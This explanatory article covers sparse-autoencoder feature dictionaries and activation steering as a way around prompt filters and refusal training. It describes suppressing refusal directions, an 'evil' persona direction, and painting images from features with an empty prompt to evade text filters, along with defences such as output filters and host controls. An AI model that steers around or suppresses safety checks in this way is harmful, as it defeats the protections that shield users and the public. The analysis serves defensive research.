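# Feature steering as a way around prompt filters and refusal training

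## What are feature dictionaries, steering and prompt filters?

Feature steering changes what an AI model writes or draws by editing the numbers the model computes while it runs, without changing the user's typed request. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use steering partly as a test. They find an internal pattern that seems to go with a concept such as coffee, strengthen it, and see whether the model starts writing about coffee. Several groups now publish large catalogues of these patterns, with software for adjusting them. This creates a security problem because much of the protection around commercial models consists of programs that check the user's words, which steering doesn't change.

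### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. An activation is the list at one layer for one token. Image models work in much the same way, with small patches of the picture in place of tokens. In the seven language models used in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), each activation has between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers.

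A single number in the list rarely means anything on its own, because it tends to rise for several unrelated topics. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has numbers, so it stores each concept as a direction, a particular mixture of all the numbers, and the directions overlap a little. A direction that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept is called a feature. How well this picture of one concept per direction holds up is still an open question, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) notes that some researchers contest it.

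### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns them from a great many activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, and training adjusts it until the sum comes close to the original. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied a version called TopK to OpenAI's GPT-4, and many later dictionaries follow it. Without some added constants, it comes down to two equations:

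z = TopK(W_e x)

x̂ = W_d z

Here x is the activation, a column of n numbers. W_e, the encoder, is a table with m rows and n columns, where m is the number of features and is much larger than n. Multiplying W_e by x gives m scores, one per feature. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which leaves z, a list of m numbers that are nearly all zero. W_d, the decoder, has n rows and m columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. Multiplying W_d by z adds up the k chosen directions, each multiplied by its score. The result, x̂, is the rebuilt activation.

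The missing constants, called biases, shift the numbers before and after encoding. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which trains SAEs on an image model, gives the full formula, which subtracts one fixed vector from x, adds another to the scores, sets negative scores to zero, and adds the first vector back at the end. A TopK SAE is trained to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂. Earlier SAEs had no fixed k. Their training instead penalized large scores, which pulled every score towards zero. Gao and colleagues found this penalty harder to tune than a fixed k.

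In a toy example, the activation is three numbers, x = (1.6, 1.0, 1.3), the dictionary has four features with invented labels, and k is 2. Each encoder row equals the matching decoder column.

| Invented label | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| sea travel | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2.0 |
| questions | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 |
| pirate speech | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.5 |
| astronomy | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −0.44 |

The score for sea travel is 1.6 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0 + 1.3 × 0.8 = 2.0, and the other scores are calculated the same way. TopK keeps sea travel and questions. The decoder then gives x̂ = 2.0 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1.0 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.2, 1.0, 1.6). The difference between x and x̂ is (0.4, 0, −0.3), which in this example is the half unit of pirate speech that TopK dropped.

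A feature dictionary is the full set of features that an SAE has learned for one layer. The Qwen Team's SAEs have between about 32,000 and 128,000 features for each layer and use 50 or 100 of them to describe each token. The same equations also work for image generators. *TIDE* (2025) applies them to a diffusion transformer, a model that makes a picture by removing noise step by step.

An SAE always loses some information when it rebuilds a model's activations, so even a very large dictionary is a partial list of what the model represents. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million features, about 7% of them dead (they no longer responded to anything). When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the rebuilt ones, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget.

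### Where the labels come from

An SAE produces numbered directions without names. The Qwen Team describe two ways to label them. In the contrastive method, researchers choose a concept, collect texts with and without it, run both sets through the encoder, and look for the features whose average scores differ most. In automatic interpretation, software gathers passages on which a given feature is active, and a language model writes a short description of what they share. Most published labels come from the automatic method because a dictionary has tens of thousands of entries.

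*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes how Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, labeled features. Goodfire showed Anthropic's model Claude passages that activated a feature at every level from weak to strong, and asked what they had in common. It then scored each label by whether a reader given only the label could tell a passage that activates the feature from one that doesn't. The labels were worst for many of the most influential features. Those features often activate on punctuation marks or special formatting tokens, where Llama 3 seems to store information about the surrounding text, and Claude tended to name the token and miss the information.

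A label can also pass such a test and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly because it covered every case where the feature was active, even though it also covered many where it was not.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked for such errors in a public dictionary for Meta's Llama 3.1. One feature labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". When they turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, it used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A Morocco feature responded to "morsel" and "morals", and a feature supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these examples, and the same dictionary contained a different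 coffee feature that matched its label in English, German and Japanese.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common the errors are. Three experts each judged fewer than 170 items by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements, not very accurately, to all 16,384 features of one dictionary for Google's Gemma 2. Between 45 and 51% of the features were rated well explained, depending on the expert, but the method is too imprecise to support more than "about half". Most of the other features showed no coherent pattern, so rewriting their labels would not have helped. The finding about automatic scores may matter more. In a hand-checked sample, a procedure that relied on the scores alone passed 58% of the patternless features as well explained. A host that searches the labels to decide which features to withhold inherits all of these mistakes.

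### Steering

The Qwen Team write the basic operation as

h′ = h + αd

where h is the activation (the x of the earlier equations), d is the direction of the chosen feature, and α is a number that sets the strength. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The model carries on through its remaining layers with h′ in place of h. Its parameters, the numbers fixed in training, do not change.

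In the toy case, h = (1.6, 1.0, 1.3), the pirate-speech direction d is (0.8, 0, −0.6), and α is 2. Then h′ = (1.6 + 1.6, 1.0 + 0, 1.3 − 1.2) = (3.2, 1.0, 0.1). Running the encoder again raises the pirate-speech score from 0.5 to 2.5, making it the strongest of the four features. Sea travel and questions stay at 2.0 and 1.0, but astronomy rises from −0.44 to 0.52 even though the steering didn't target it. With four directions in three dimensions, some must overlap, so adding one direction also changes the scores of features that overlap with it. Dictionaries with far more features than the activation has numbers have the same problem on a larger scale.

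Some tools set a feature to a target value chosen by the user, which is called clamping. Jørgensen and Hansen describe encoding the activation, overwriting one score, decoding, and adding back whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild. Because the decoder only adds up directions, this is the same equation with α equal to the new score minus the old one. The effect of a given α depends on the model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found activations about 45 times longer in one small model than in another, so an α large enough to overwhelm one would have little effect on the other. A steering interface is a website, API or program that lets a user steer a model, and it generally hides these details behind a search box for feature labels and a strength setting.

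The effect of changing a feature's setting is less predictable than its label suggests. A label usually describes the text that makes a feature respond, which may differ from what the feature makes the model write. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates these two roles and finds that features with a strong effect on output steer well, while features that only detect a concept steer poorly even when they look relevant. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares 90 SAEs and finds only a weak link between how interpretable their features are and how well those features steer (a rank correlation of about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

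Steering a single feature can have odd results. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a feature labelled as the model's disclaimer about being an AI. At a moderate setting, the model dropped the disclaimer and answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. When Ronge and colleagues slightly amplified a tennis feature and asked the model for its favourite sport, its answer changed from baseball to soccer. Doubling the strength changed the answer to tennis.

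Better feature labels improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the strength for each feature separately. On AxBench, a steering benchmark where SAEs had earlier done badly, features selected this way came close to LoRA, a light form of retraining, but still fell short of asking for the concept in the prompt. Some of the reported unreliability therefore seems to come from picking the wrong feature, and a patient user with good test data can expect more control than the published labels offer.

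### The pirate test

Goodfire gave a harmless demonstration of steering in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), which accompanied a since-deprecated steering API. Goodfire asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to describe the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude graded each answer from 0 to 100 on how coherent it was and how much it sounded like a pirate.

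At a strength of 0.4 on Goodfire's scale, a few touches of pirate speech appeared. Around 0.5 the style changed completely and the grade jumped. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, but the size of the galaxy was wrong. By 1.0 many facts were wrong, with astronomical quantities reduced to everyday sizes and given in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4 every factual claim in the answer was false, but the grade was still high.

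The grader was not asked to assess factual accuracy. Goodfire suggests adding a separate check for it, and says that the mechanism behind the damage is unknown. Other automatic checks also miss problems. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined the standard detectors for broken output, which look for repeated loops and abnormal lengths. In some steered conditions, the detectors found no failures even though vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of its normal level.

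Experiments on misuse usually measure the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A judge, often another language model, decides which responses count as answers. If the judge checks only whether the model complied, an answer full of errors counts the same as a correct one, so a high compliance rate under strong steering may overstate what an attacker gets.

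### Prompt filters, refusal training and output filters

Companies that host a generative model usually protect it at three points: before the model runs, in the model itself, and after it produces an output.

A prompt filter is a classifier that checks the user's input and blocks requests it flags as harmful. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes two such checks, neither of which alters the image generator. First, a language model compares the request with the company's policies before anything reaches the generator. A separate monitor then checks all the text and any pictures the user supplied.

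Refusal training alters the model itself. Developers fine-tune it on examples of the right response to harmful requests, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for refusing when it should. This training changes the model's parameters, so its effects are present in every copy, including copies of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The training affects the model's answers through activations, the numbers the model computes as it responds, and steering edits these numbers.

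Even without steering, trained refusals depend heavily on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material. The model fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's newer method, safe-completion training, grades the answer by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. OpenAI has also made the refusal boundary adjustable. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to act more cautiously with users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

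An output filter checks the finished text or image before the user receives it. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, the same monitor checks both the inputs and the final image. OpenAI tested the full system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. With the Sunburst version of the model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that reached the user. For sexual content, the filters blocked 89.1% of the attempts, and 10.4% led to a safe image. The published figures combine blocked prompts with blocked images, so they do not show how well the output filter would work if the prompt seemed harmless.

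Anthropic built a comparable pair of filters for text. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked the input and another checked the output. Together they raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38%. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), instead uses classifiers that evaluate the request and the answer together. The production version begins with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of its text.

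## What can a prompt filter not see when a user steers?

A prompt filter's decision depends only on the text it receives. Write F(p) for that decision, allow or block, on a prompt p. The model's output y depends on the prompt and also on the steering setting s, meaning which directions the user adds and how strongly:

y = M(p, s)

M is the model, and s = 0 means no steering. Most models choose words partly at random, which doesn't affect the argument. Since s does not appear in F(p), the filter makes the same decision for every value of s.

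Suppose a prompt leads to a harmless answer at s = 0 and a harmful one at some other setting. A filter that allows the prompt lets the harmful answer through, while one that blocks it also blocks everyone who sends the same prompt without steering. A larger classifier or better training data would not help, because the filter receives the same input in both cases.

In a harmless example from May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Willison, in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". A prompt filter meant to block talk of bridges would have let both questions through, because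 neither mentioned bridges and Anthropic had not added any hidden instructions to the prompt.

### Could the filter check the steering as well?

A host knows which steering settings its users choose, so it could replace F(p) with a check on both the prompt p and the settings s. This is sometimes easy. For example, Goodfire's former steering API, Ember, had a mode called Auto Steer that found features and strengths from a short written prompt, which an ordinary text classifier can check. When a user picks features by hand, the host can check only the features' labels, and about half the features in the dictionary that Kim and colleagues examined lacked a good explanation. If the user supplies a direction as raw numbers, there is no label to check.

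The host might instead look for a prompt with the same effect as the steering, and filter that. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that such a prompt almost certainly does not exist, if "the same effect" means the same activations. A model accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts, and the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a direction moves an activation off its point, and the chance that it lands exactly on another is zero. The proof covers random directions and directions calculated as the difference between the activations from two sets of texts. Even a direction designed to match another prompt's activation at one token will not match it at the next. The proof assumes ordinary training from a random start and does not cover models that round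 their numbers to save memory.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, since almost any change to a list of continuous numbers would miss a finite set of points. It also concerns only internal states, and different states can lead to the same words, so some prompt might still produce the same harmful text. The experiments are more informative. In three small models, Mishra and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, which recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced the normal, unsteered answer. A host that used this method to translate steering into text would therefore usually be filtering the prompt it already had.

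### An innocent prompt or a weaker refusal?

Discussions of steering attacks often conflate two claims. The first, the filter gap, is that a user can type an innocent prompt and introduce the harm through steering, so the prompt contains nothing for the filter to flag. The second, weakened refusals, is that a user can type an openly harmful request and steering will make the model answer it.

Mishra and colleagues asked a small Llama model how to get ahead in a career quickly while adding a direction for an "evil" persona, and the advice changed from setting clear goals to sabotage. Nothing in that prompt would trigger a filter. They also suppressed the model's refusal direction and asked for a program to hack into a secure network, and the model began to comply. A prompt filter could have blocked that request, because steering had not changed its wording.

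To demonstrate the filter gap, researchers need harmless prompts that give harmful answers only under steering. They test for weakened refusals by comparing how often a model complies with harmful prompts with and without steering. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six models and a standard set of harmful requests. Steering alone usually moved the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points, up or down depending on the direction, and the shifts were larger when they added a simple text attack. The models had no prompt filter in front of them, so the results cannot show how many of the requests a filter would have stopped.

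The two weaknesses also need different defences. When steering weakens refusals, a prompt filter still helps, and so does training that makes refusals harder to dislodge. Neither does much about the filter gap, where the request gives the model no obvious reason to refuse. Addressing that gap requires checking the steering, the activations or the output. An attack can also use both weaknesses, by wording the request mildly enough to pass the filter and steering the model to suppress any remaining tendency to refuse.

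Robustness to text attacks is weak evidence of robustness to steering. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that had extra training to withstand disturbances to its activations. Under a simple text attack it complied with none of 572 harmful prompts, but under steering it complied with 91%. They scored answers by looking for set phrases, which can show that the model stopped refusing but not that its answers were useful.

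### Who controls the steering?

Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide describes a typical hosted interface. It has the usual strength setting and feature search, which Neuronpedia says covers more than 50 million features and vectors. Signed-in users can also enter their own vector, but users can steer only the models that the host has enabled. Because the model runs on the host's computers, the host can withhold features and filter inputs and outputs, as Goodfire did with Ember, according to McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*.

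Someone who downloads an open-weight model and a published feature dictionary can steer the model without a host, and nobody can force them to run a prompt filter. In a tutorial imitating Anthropic's demo, dlouapre used a public dictionary to make Llama 3.1 8B talk obsessively about the Eiffel Tower.

In the remaining situation, the developer of a service steers the model and its users can only type prompts. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who steer a model to refuse fewer harmless requests or to write in JSON, a structured data format. The paper assumes that the attacker can neither see nor change the steering.

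| Situation | What the person controls | Protections that still operate | Who could enforce a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted steering interface | The prompt, the features and their strengths, sometimes a custom vector | The host's limits on models and features, its output filter, and its prompt filter if the prompt itself is harmful; refusal training, possibly weakened | The host |
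| Person running an open-weight model with a published dictionary | Everything, including the model's parameters | Refusal training, until the person steers around it or trains it away | Nobody after release; before release, the publishers of the model and dictionary |
| Ordinary user of a service whose developer steers it | The prompt only | Prompt and output filters; refusal training, possibly weakened by the developer's steering | The developer |

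Ordinary users of a steered service cannot exploit the filter gap because they cannot change s, but the steering may weaken the model's refusals. After Xiong and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B towards compliance using only harmless examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2% to 38.5%. They advise developers to treat a steering vector like a software patch and repeat their safety tests whenever they change the vector, its strength or the layers where they apply it. An operator can also steer for safety. Neuronpedia hosts a demo, made with Anthropic, of a Llama 70B model with a cap on certain activations, and says the capped model produces fewer harmful, sycophantic and jailbroken responses.

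### What does misuse require?

Let S be the set of steering settings that an interface permits, and let G(y) be an output filter's decision on output y. To exploit the filter gap, a user needs a prompt p that F allows and a setting s in S such that M(p, s) is harmful and G lets it through. A host can stop the attack by making any one of these four conditions fail.

Steering can only elicit content that the model is able to produce. It rearranges what the model already represents, sometimes badly, as when Goodfire's pirate lost the facts about the Andromeda Galaxy. Image models differ greatly in what they can produce. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 6,432 prompts for risky images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 complied with 98% of the sexually explicit prompts and PixArt-alpha with 21%, probably because PixArt's developers had built a restriction into its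 parameters. On most other kinds of risky content, PixArt complied about as often as the other models. The paper did not test steering, which might recover content that training has suppressed but not removed.

A suitable direction must also exist, and the user has to find it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that simple arithmetic on activations is enough to bypass safety training, but that steering is unreliable for behaviour tied to facts or identity. In the Eiffel Tower tutorial, dlouapre found only a narrow range of useful strengths, and the best value varied with the prompt. At the best overall setting, the answers scored about 0.75 out of 2 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following instructions and 1.0 for fluency. A plain instruction in the system prompt did better. An attacker may therefore get poor results from a single feature chosen by its label.

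Better methods for choosing features will make it easier to get around prompt filters and refusal training by steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a feature's position among the others to predict how readily it will steer, and acknowledges that this could help people suppress refusals. A safety team could use the same predictions to flag features that respond to small changes and disturb their neighbours. Some directions an attacker might want already exist as safety tools. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that a direction that makes a model safer may make it less safe when its sign is reversed.

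Users can apply only the steering settings that the interface allows, and the interface is where a host has the most direct control. The host can restrict the models, the features, the range of strengths and whether users may enter their own vectors. With some interfaces, such as Goodfire's image tool Paint With Ember, users don't need to type a prompt, so the prompt filter F has no text to check.

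### What do output filters still catch?

Steering cannot hide a harmful result from a filter that checks only the output y, because the harmful words or pixels have to be in y for the user to benefit. The filter's decision is the same for identical outputs, however users obtained them. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* therefore recommends safeguards that operate after generation.

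Output filters miss a good deal of harmful text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open output filter for text that is about as accurate as the best open alternatives. On 12,347 answers from six benchmarks, it missed 19.5% of the harmful ones and flagged 14.3% of the safe ones. Its average F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed harm and false alarms, was 83.6. The filter in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) scored 79.7 on a different collection of text answers.

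Judging answers also seems harder than judging requests. Lenin and colleagues use separate filters for prompts and answers, and the prompt filter had the higher F1 on all three benchmarks that label both. The widest gap was 95.9 to 71.9. So a user who steers from an innocent prompt avoids the easier check and leaves the host relying on the harder one.

Many output filters read the prompt as well as the answer, and steering could make this a weakness. Lenin and colleagues first trained their filter on data in which nearly every harmful answer was harmful from its first word. They then tested it on 332 pairs of answers, each with one safe and one harmful answer to the same prompt. The filter classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In all the others it flagged both answers or neither, which suggests that its classifications depended mostly on the prompt. Such a filter would probably pass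 a harmful answer to a harmless prompt, although Lenin and colleagues did not test steered models. They corrected much of the problem by training on matched pairs. In an earlier round of this work, the version best at detecting harm partway through an answer had a lower overall F1, so they released a compromise.

A filter that checks only the output can miss harm that the prompt would reveal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who got a model to answer in disguised language that looked innocent without the question. When Anthropic switched to a classifier that read the two together, testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query. The prompt helps when it explains the disguise, but if the harm comes from steering, the prompt may make the answer look safer than it is. A host that lets users steer therefore has reason to judge the output both with its prompt and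 alone.

The evidence is worse for images. Zhang and colleagues added different filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted the prompts that still produced the risky image in at least one of two attempts.

| Filter | What it checks | All 14 categories | Explicit sexual content | Weapons and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% | 98% | 85% |
| Keyword list | Prompt | 12% | 2% | 22% |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 17% | 1% | 11% |
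| NSFW-I | Image | 66% | 17% | 82% |
| Q16 | Image | 51% | 83% | 37% |

The keyword list has an unfair advantage because Zhang and colleagues wrote it to cover the categories in their own benchmark. The image filters date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may do better. Zhang and colleagues' own detector reached 91.8% accuracy, but only when given a description of what to look for in each image, which a live service would not have. Still, each image filter worked well on some categories and barely at all on others, and the prompt filters that made up for those gaps can't do so when the prompt is harmless.

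To learn how safe its steering interface is, a host should therefore test the output filter by itself, on steered outputs from harmless prompts. A block rate for the whole system may mostly reflect the prompt filter.

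## Can an image be made from features without a prompt?

An image can be made from features without a prompt. In 2025, Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduced Paint With Ember, a public tool that lets users make a picture by painting concepts, such as a dog or a boat, onto a canvas. The tool uses SDXL-Turbo, a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters that needs only one to four rounds of noise removal per picture, so the picture appears almost as fast as the user paints.

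### How painting works

The tool edits activations at one early layer, where SDXL-Turbo determines the overall composition. That layer represents the image as a 16 by 16 grid, with one activation for each of the 256 patches. Goodfire trained an SAE with 10,240 features on these activations. The SAE uses ten features per patch on average, but it can use more for a crowded patch and fewer for an empty one.

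To label a feature, Goodfire gave SDXL-Turbo an empty prompt, steered it towards that feature, and showed three of the resulting pictures to Claude. These labels describe what a feature does to the output, unlike most labels for language model features.

A typical picture has hundreds of active features, too many for anyone to adjust by hand. Goodfire groups them with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a method that approximates one large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones:

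V ≈ AB

The table V holds the feature scores, with a row for each patch and a column for each feature. A records how strongly each group is present in each patch, and B lists how much of each feature each group contains. None of the three tables may contain negative numbers, so groups cannot cancel each other out. Goodfire calls the groups factors, and the app calls them concepts. Three to eight groups per picture usually gave the most intuitive results.

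A toy example has four patches in a row and three features with the invented labels fur, snout and grass. NMF finds two concepts, a dog with the recipe (2, 1, 0) and a lawn with the recipe (0, 0, 4).

| Patch | Dog | Lawn | Fur | Snout | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The dog and lawn columns form A, and the last three columns form V. If a user erases the lawn from patch 4 and paints the dog there, the patch's row in A changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Multiplying the new row by B gives the scores (2, 1, 0). The SAE's decoder turns those scores into an activation, which SDXL-Turbo uses to complete the picture.

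Dragging a concept moves its entries in A to other patches. Users can also edit the recipes in B, which is how Goodfire turned a sailboat into something more like a ship with large sails. The features are the same for every picture, but the concepts vary because the app runs NMF separately on each one. A vision-language model then names the concepts. For one picture, the names were "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field".

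Withholding dangerous features is harder when an image depends on a group of features. No single feature in Goodfire's dictionary seemed to represent a whole cat's head. A blend of features produced one, but the strongest feature in the blend produced only an odd creature on its own. A host could therefore withhold every feature labelled with a banned subject, and users could still assemble that subject from other features.

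Other features represent actions or relationships. When Goodfire painted a feature for "squaring up to fight" between two animals, the animals turned to face each other and bared their teeth. A feature for putting hands to the face in distress adapted to whatever it was painted on, so a monkey used its paws. Many harmful pictures combine things that are harmless separately, so reviewing features one by one would miss them. A host would have to check the whole painted canvas or the finished picture.

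### Nothing for the prompt filter to read

Goodfire reports that generation works well from the painted canvas alone, with no prompt. The public version does accept text, but only to set the style. Goodfire had tried open-ended prompts earlier, but the text and the painting interacted in confusing ways when they conflicted, and users preferred the simpler version.

In Paint With Ember, steering can supply both the subject and the layout of an image while the prompt stays empty. In the language-model examples, the prompt still set the topic. Paint With Ember is therefore the clearest demonstration of the filter gap, because a filter that checks only an empty prompt must allow every picture anyone can paint or block them all. To label the features, Goodfire made 30,720 pictures, three for each feature, all from the same empty prompt.

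A host could catch obvious cases by running a text filter on the names of the painted concepts, but a language model generates those names and can get them wrong. Goodfire found that labels were often misleading for features that mark a position, such as the corners of a picture. A name can also become outdated if a user changes the concept's recipe after the app has named it.

### The earlier SDXL-Turbo dictionaries

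Goodfire built on *One-Step is Enough* (2024), in which Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained SAEs at four places in SDXL-Turbo. They collected activations while the model generated images for 1.5 million captions, and each of their main SAEs learned 5,120 features. They also built their own painting app.

In one experiment, the EPFL researchers gave SDXL Turbo an empty prompt and switched off every feature at one of the four places except the one they wanted to examine. Features from the part of the model that handles composition often produced recognizable scenes or objects. Features from the part that handles style produced textures, and features from the part that adds local detail produced abstract images that were hard to interpret. So only some dictionaries can supply a subject without a prompt. According to the project's website, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, Goodfire used this technique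 to make the preview pictures in its feature map.

Even with an empty prompt, the picture depends on more than the feature. With no prompt and no steering, SDXL-Turbo drew something like a painting of greenery from the random starting point that Surkov and colleagues used. When they switched a feature on, the layers they did not modify still contributed to the picture.

The dictionaries also worked on models they weren't trained on. Surkov and colleagues trained them on SDXL-Turbo generating images in a single step. Without further training, the features also steered four-step SDXL-Turbo and SDXL, the slower model from which SDXL-Turbo was derived. A separate SAE trained on FLUX Schnell, a newer image model, also worked on the related model FLUX dev. Anyone assessing a dictionary's risk before release should therefore test it on closely related models too.

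Features in publicly available SAEs for SDXL-Turbo are a plausible starting point for at least one harmful use, adding nudity to pictures. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) found features associated with nudity in these SAEs and used them to train the model not to draw it. Their work does not show how well the same features would add nudity.

### A demonstration, with no reported misuse

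Goodfire's examples are dogs, dragons and boats. Goodfire did not put a prompt filter in front of the tool or try to produce forbidden images, so it did not measure how often harmful ones get through. The argument that steering can bypass a prompt filter rests on the mechanism, which is simple enough that the lack of an experiment matters less than usual. An experiment would still be needed to learn how good the harmful images are and how many of them an output filter stops.

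Some features were more specific than Goodfire expected at such an early layer, including features for Munch's painting *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and the film character Buzz Lightyear. A user could presumably get around a filter that looks for names by painting a protected character without typing its name.

Painting with Goodfire's feature dictionary alone would probably give a generic face, not a recognizable person. When a prompt named someone, the layer that Goodfire studied used general features for a human face, and later layers added the details that made the face recognizable. This makes deepfakes somewhat less of a concern, but only when the dictionary comes from this layer.

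Goodfire's launch post describes no safeguards for the image tool, though the tool may have withheld some features or filtered finished pictures. McGrath describes both kinds of safeguard for Goodfire's language-model API but does not mention images. The launch post's only restriction on what users can request is the limit on text, which Goodfire introduced to make the tool more enjoyable.

There appears to be no public report of anyone misusing Paint With Ember, but this is weak evidence that nobody has, because misuse of a hosted tool would be visible mainly to the host. Goodfire also released its SDXL-Turbo SAE on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where it was still listed in September 2026, and misuse of a downloaded copy might be visible to no one.

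### Concept Steerers: one direction, two uses

In *Concept Steerers*, Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025) train an SAE to steer a different part of the image generator, the text encoder, which converts a prompt into the numbers that guide the drawing. Their aim is mainly protective. An operator names an unwanted concept, and the method subtracts it from every prompt before the model starts to draw.

Suppose x is the encoded prompt, c is the encoded name of the concept, and E and W_d are the SAE's encoder and decoder. The direction v and the steered prompt x′ are then:

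v = W_d E(c)

x′ = x + λv

The second line is the usual steering equation with λ as the strength, so a negative λ removes the concept and a positive one adds it.

An operator who removes a concept has to know its direction, and anyone who knows that direction can also use it to add the concept. For example, let x = (1.0, 2.0) represent the prompt and v = (0.8, 0.6) the concept's direction. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0, which measures how much of the concept the prompt contains. Steering adds λv to x, and because v has length 1, the measure becomes 2.0 + λ. It rises to 3.0 when λ is 1, falls to 1.0 when λ is −1, and reaches zero when λ is −2.

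An even more negative λ pushes the measure below zero, which may explain some of the paper's harmless examples. Subtracting "minimalist" from a landscape made it maximalist, and subtracting a zoom made the view wider and blurrier. In other examples, adding a concept turned a car blue or changed a close-up of a dog into a full-body picture.

Passing the concept through the SAE seems to help. When Kim and Ghadiyaram skipped that step and added or subtracted the encoded concept directly, some unsafe content remained or the picture got worse. They show this only with sample pictures.

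### How well does removal work?

Kim and Ghadiyaram tested nudity removal on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model with few built-in restrictions. They used I2P, a collection of prompts from real users, and four collections of adversarial prompts, which often look like nonsense but lead image models to produce unsafe pictures. They checked the results with NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector.

| Test set | Prompts | Flagged without steering | Flagged with steering |
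|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | 17.8% | 0.36% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 3 sets of 95 | 88.10% | 7.02% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 | 95.70% | 6.00% |
| P4D | 151 | 98.70% | 1.99% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 142 | 69.70% | 2.11% |

Across the four adversarial sets, the average fell from 88.05% to 4.28%. (The paper prints the first average as 87.05%, but its four figures average 88.05%.) The adversarial results are more convincing than the I2P results because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on the I2P prompts themselves and, for I2P, used the strength that gave the lowest rate there.

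Steering had little effect on ordinary pictures. In a study with 50 pairs of safe images, 22 volunteers preferred the steered version in 44.7% of their choices and the original in 44.9%. The score on a standard measure of how well pictures match their prompts fell from 31.3 to 30.8. Each picture took 3.16 seconds to generate with steering and 3.02 without. TraSCE, the closest competitor among methods that don't change the model's parameters, took 15.62 seconds.

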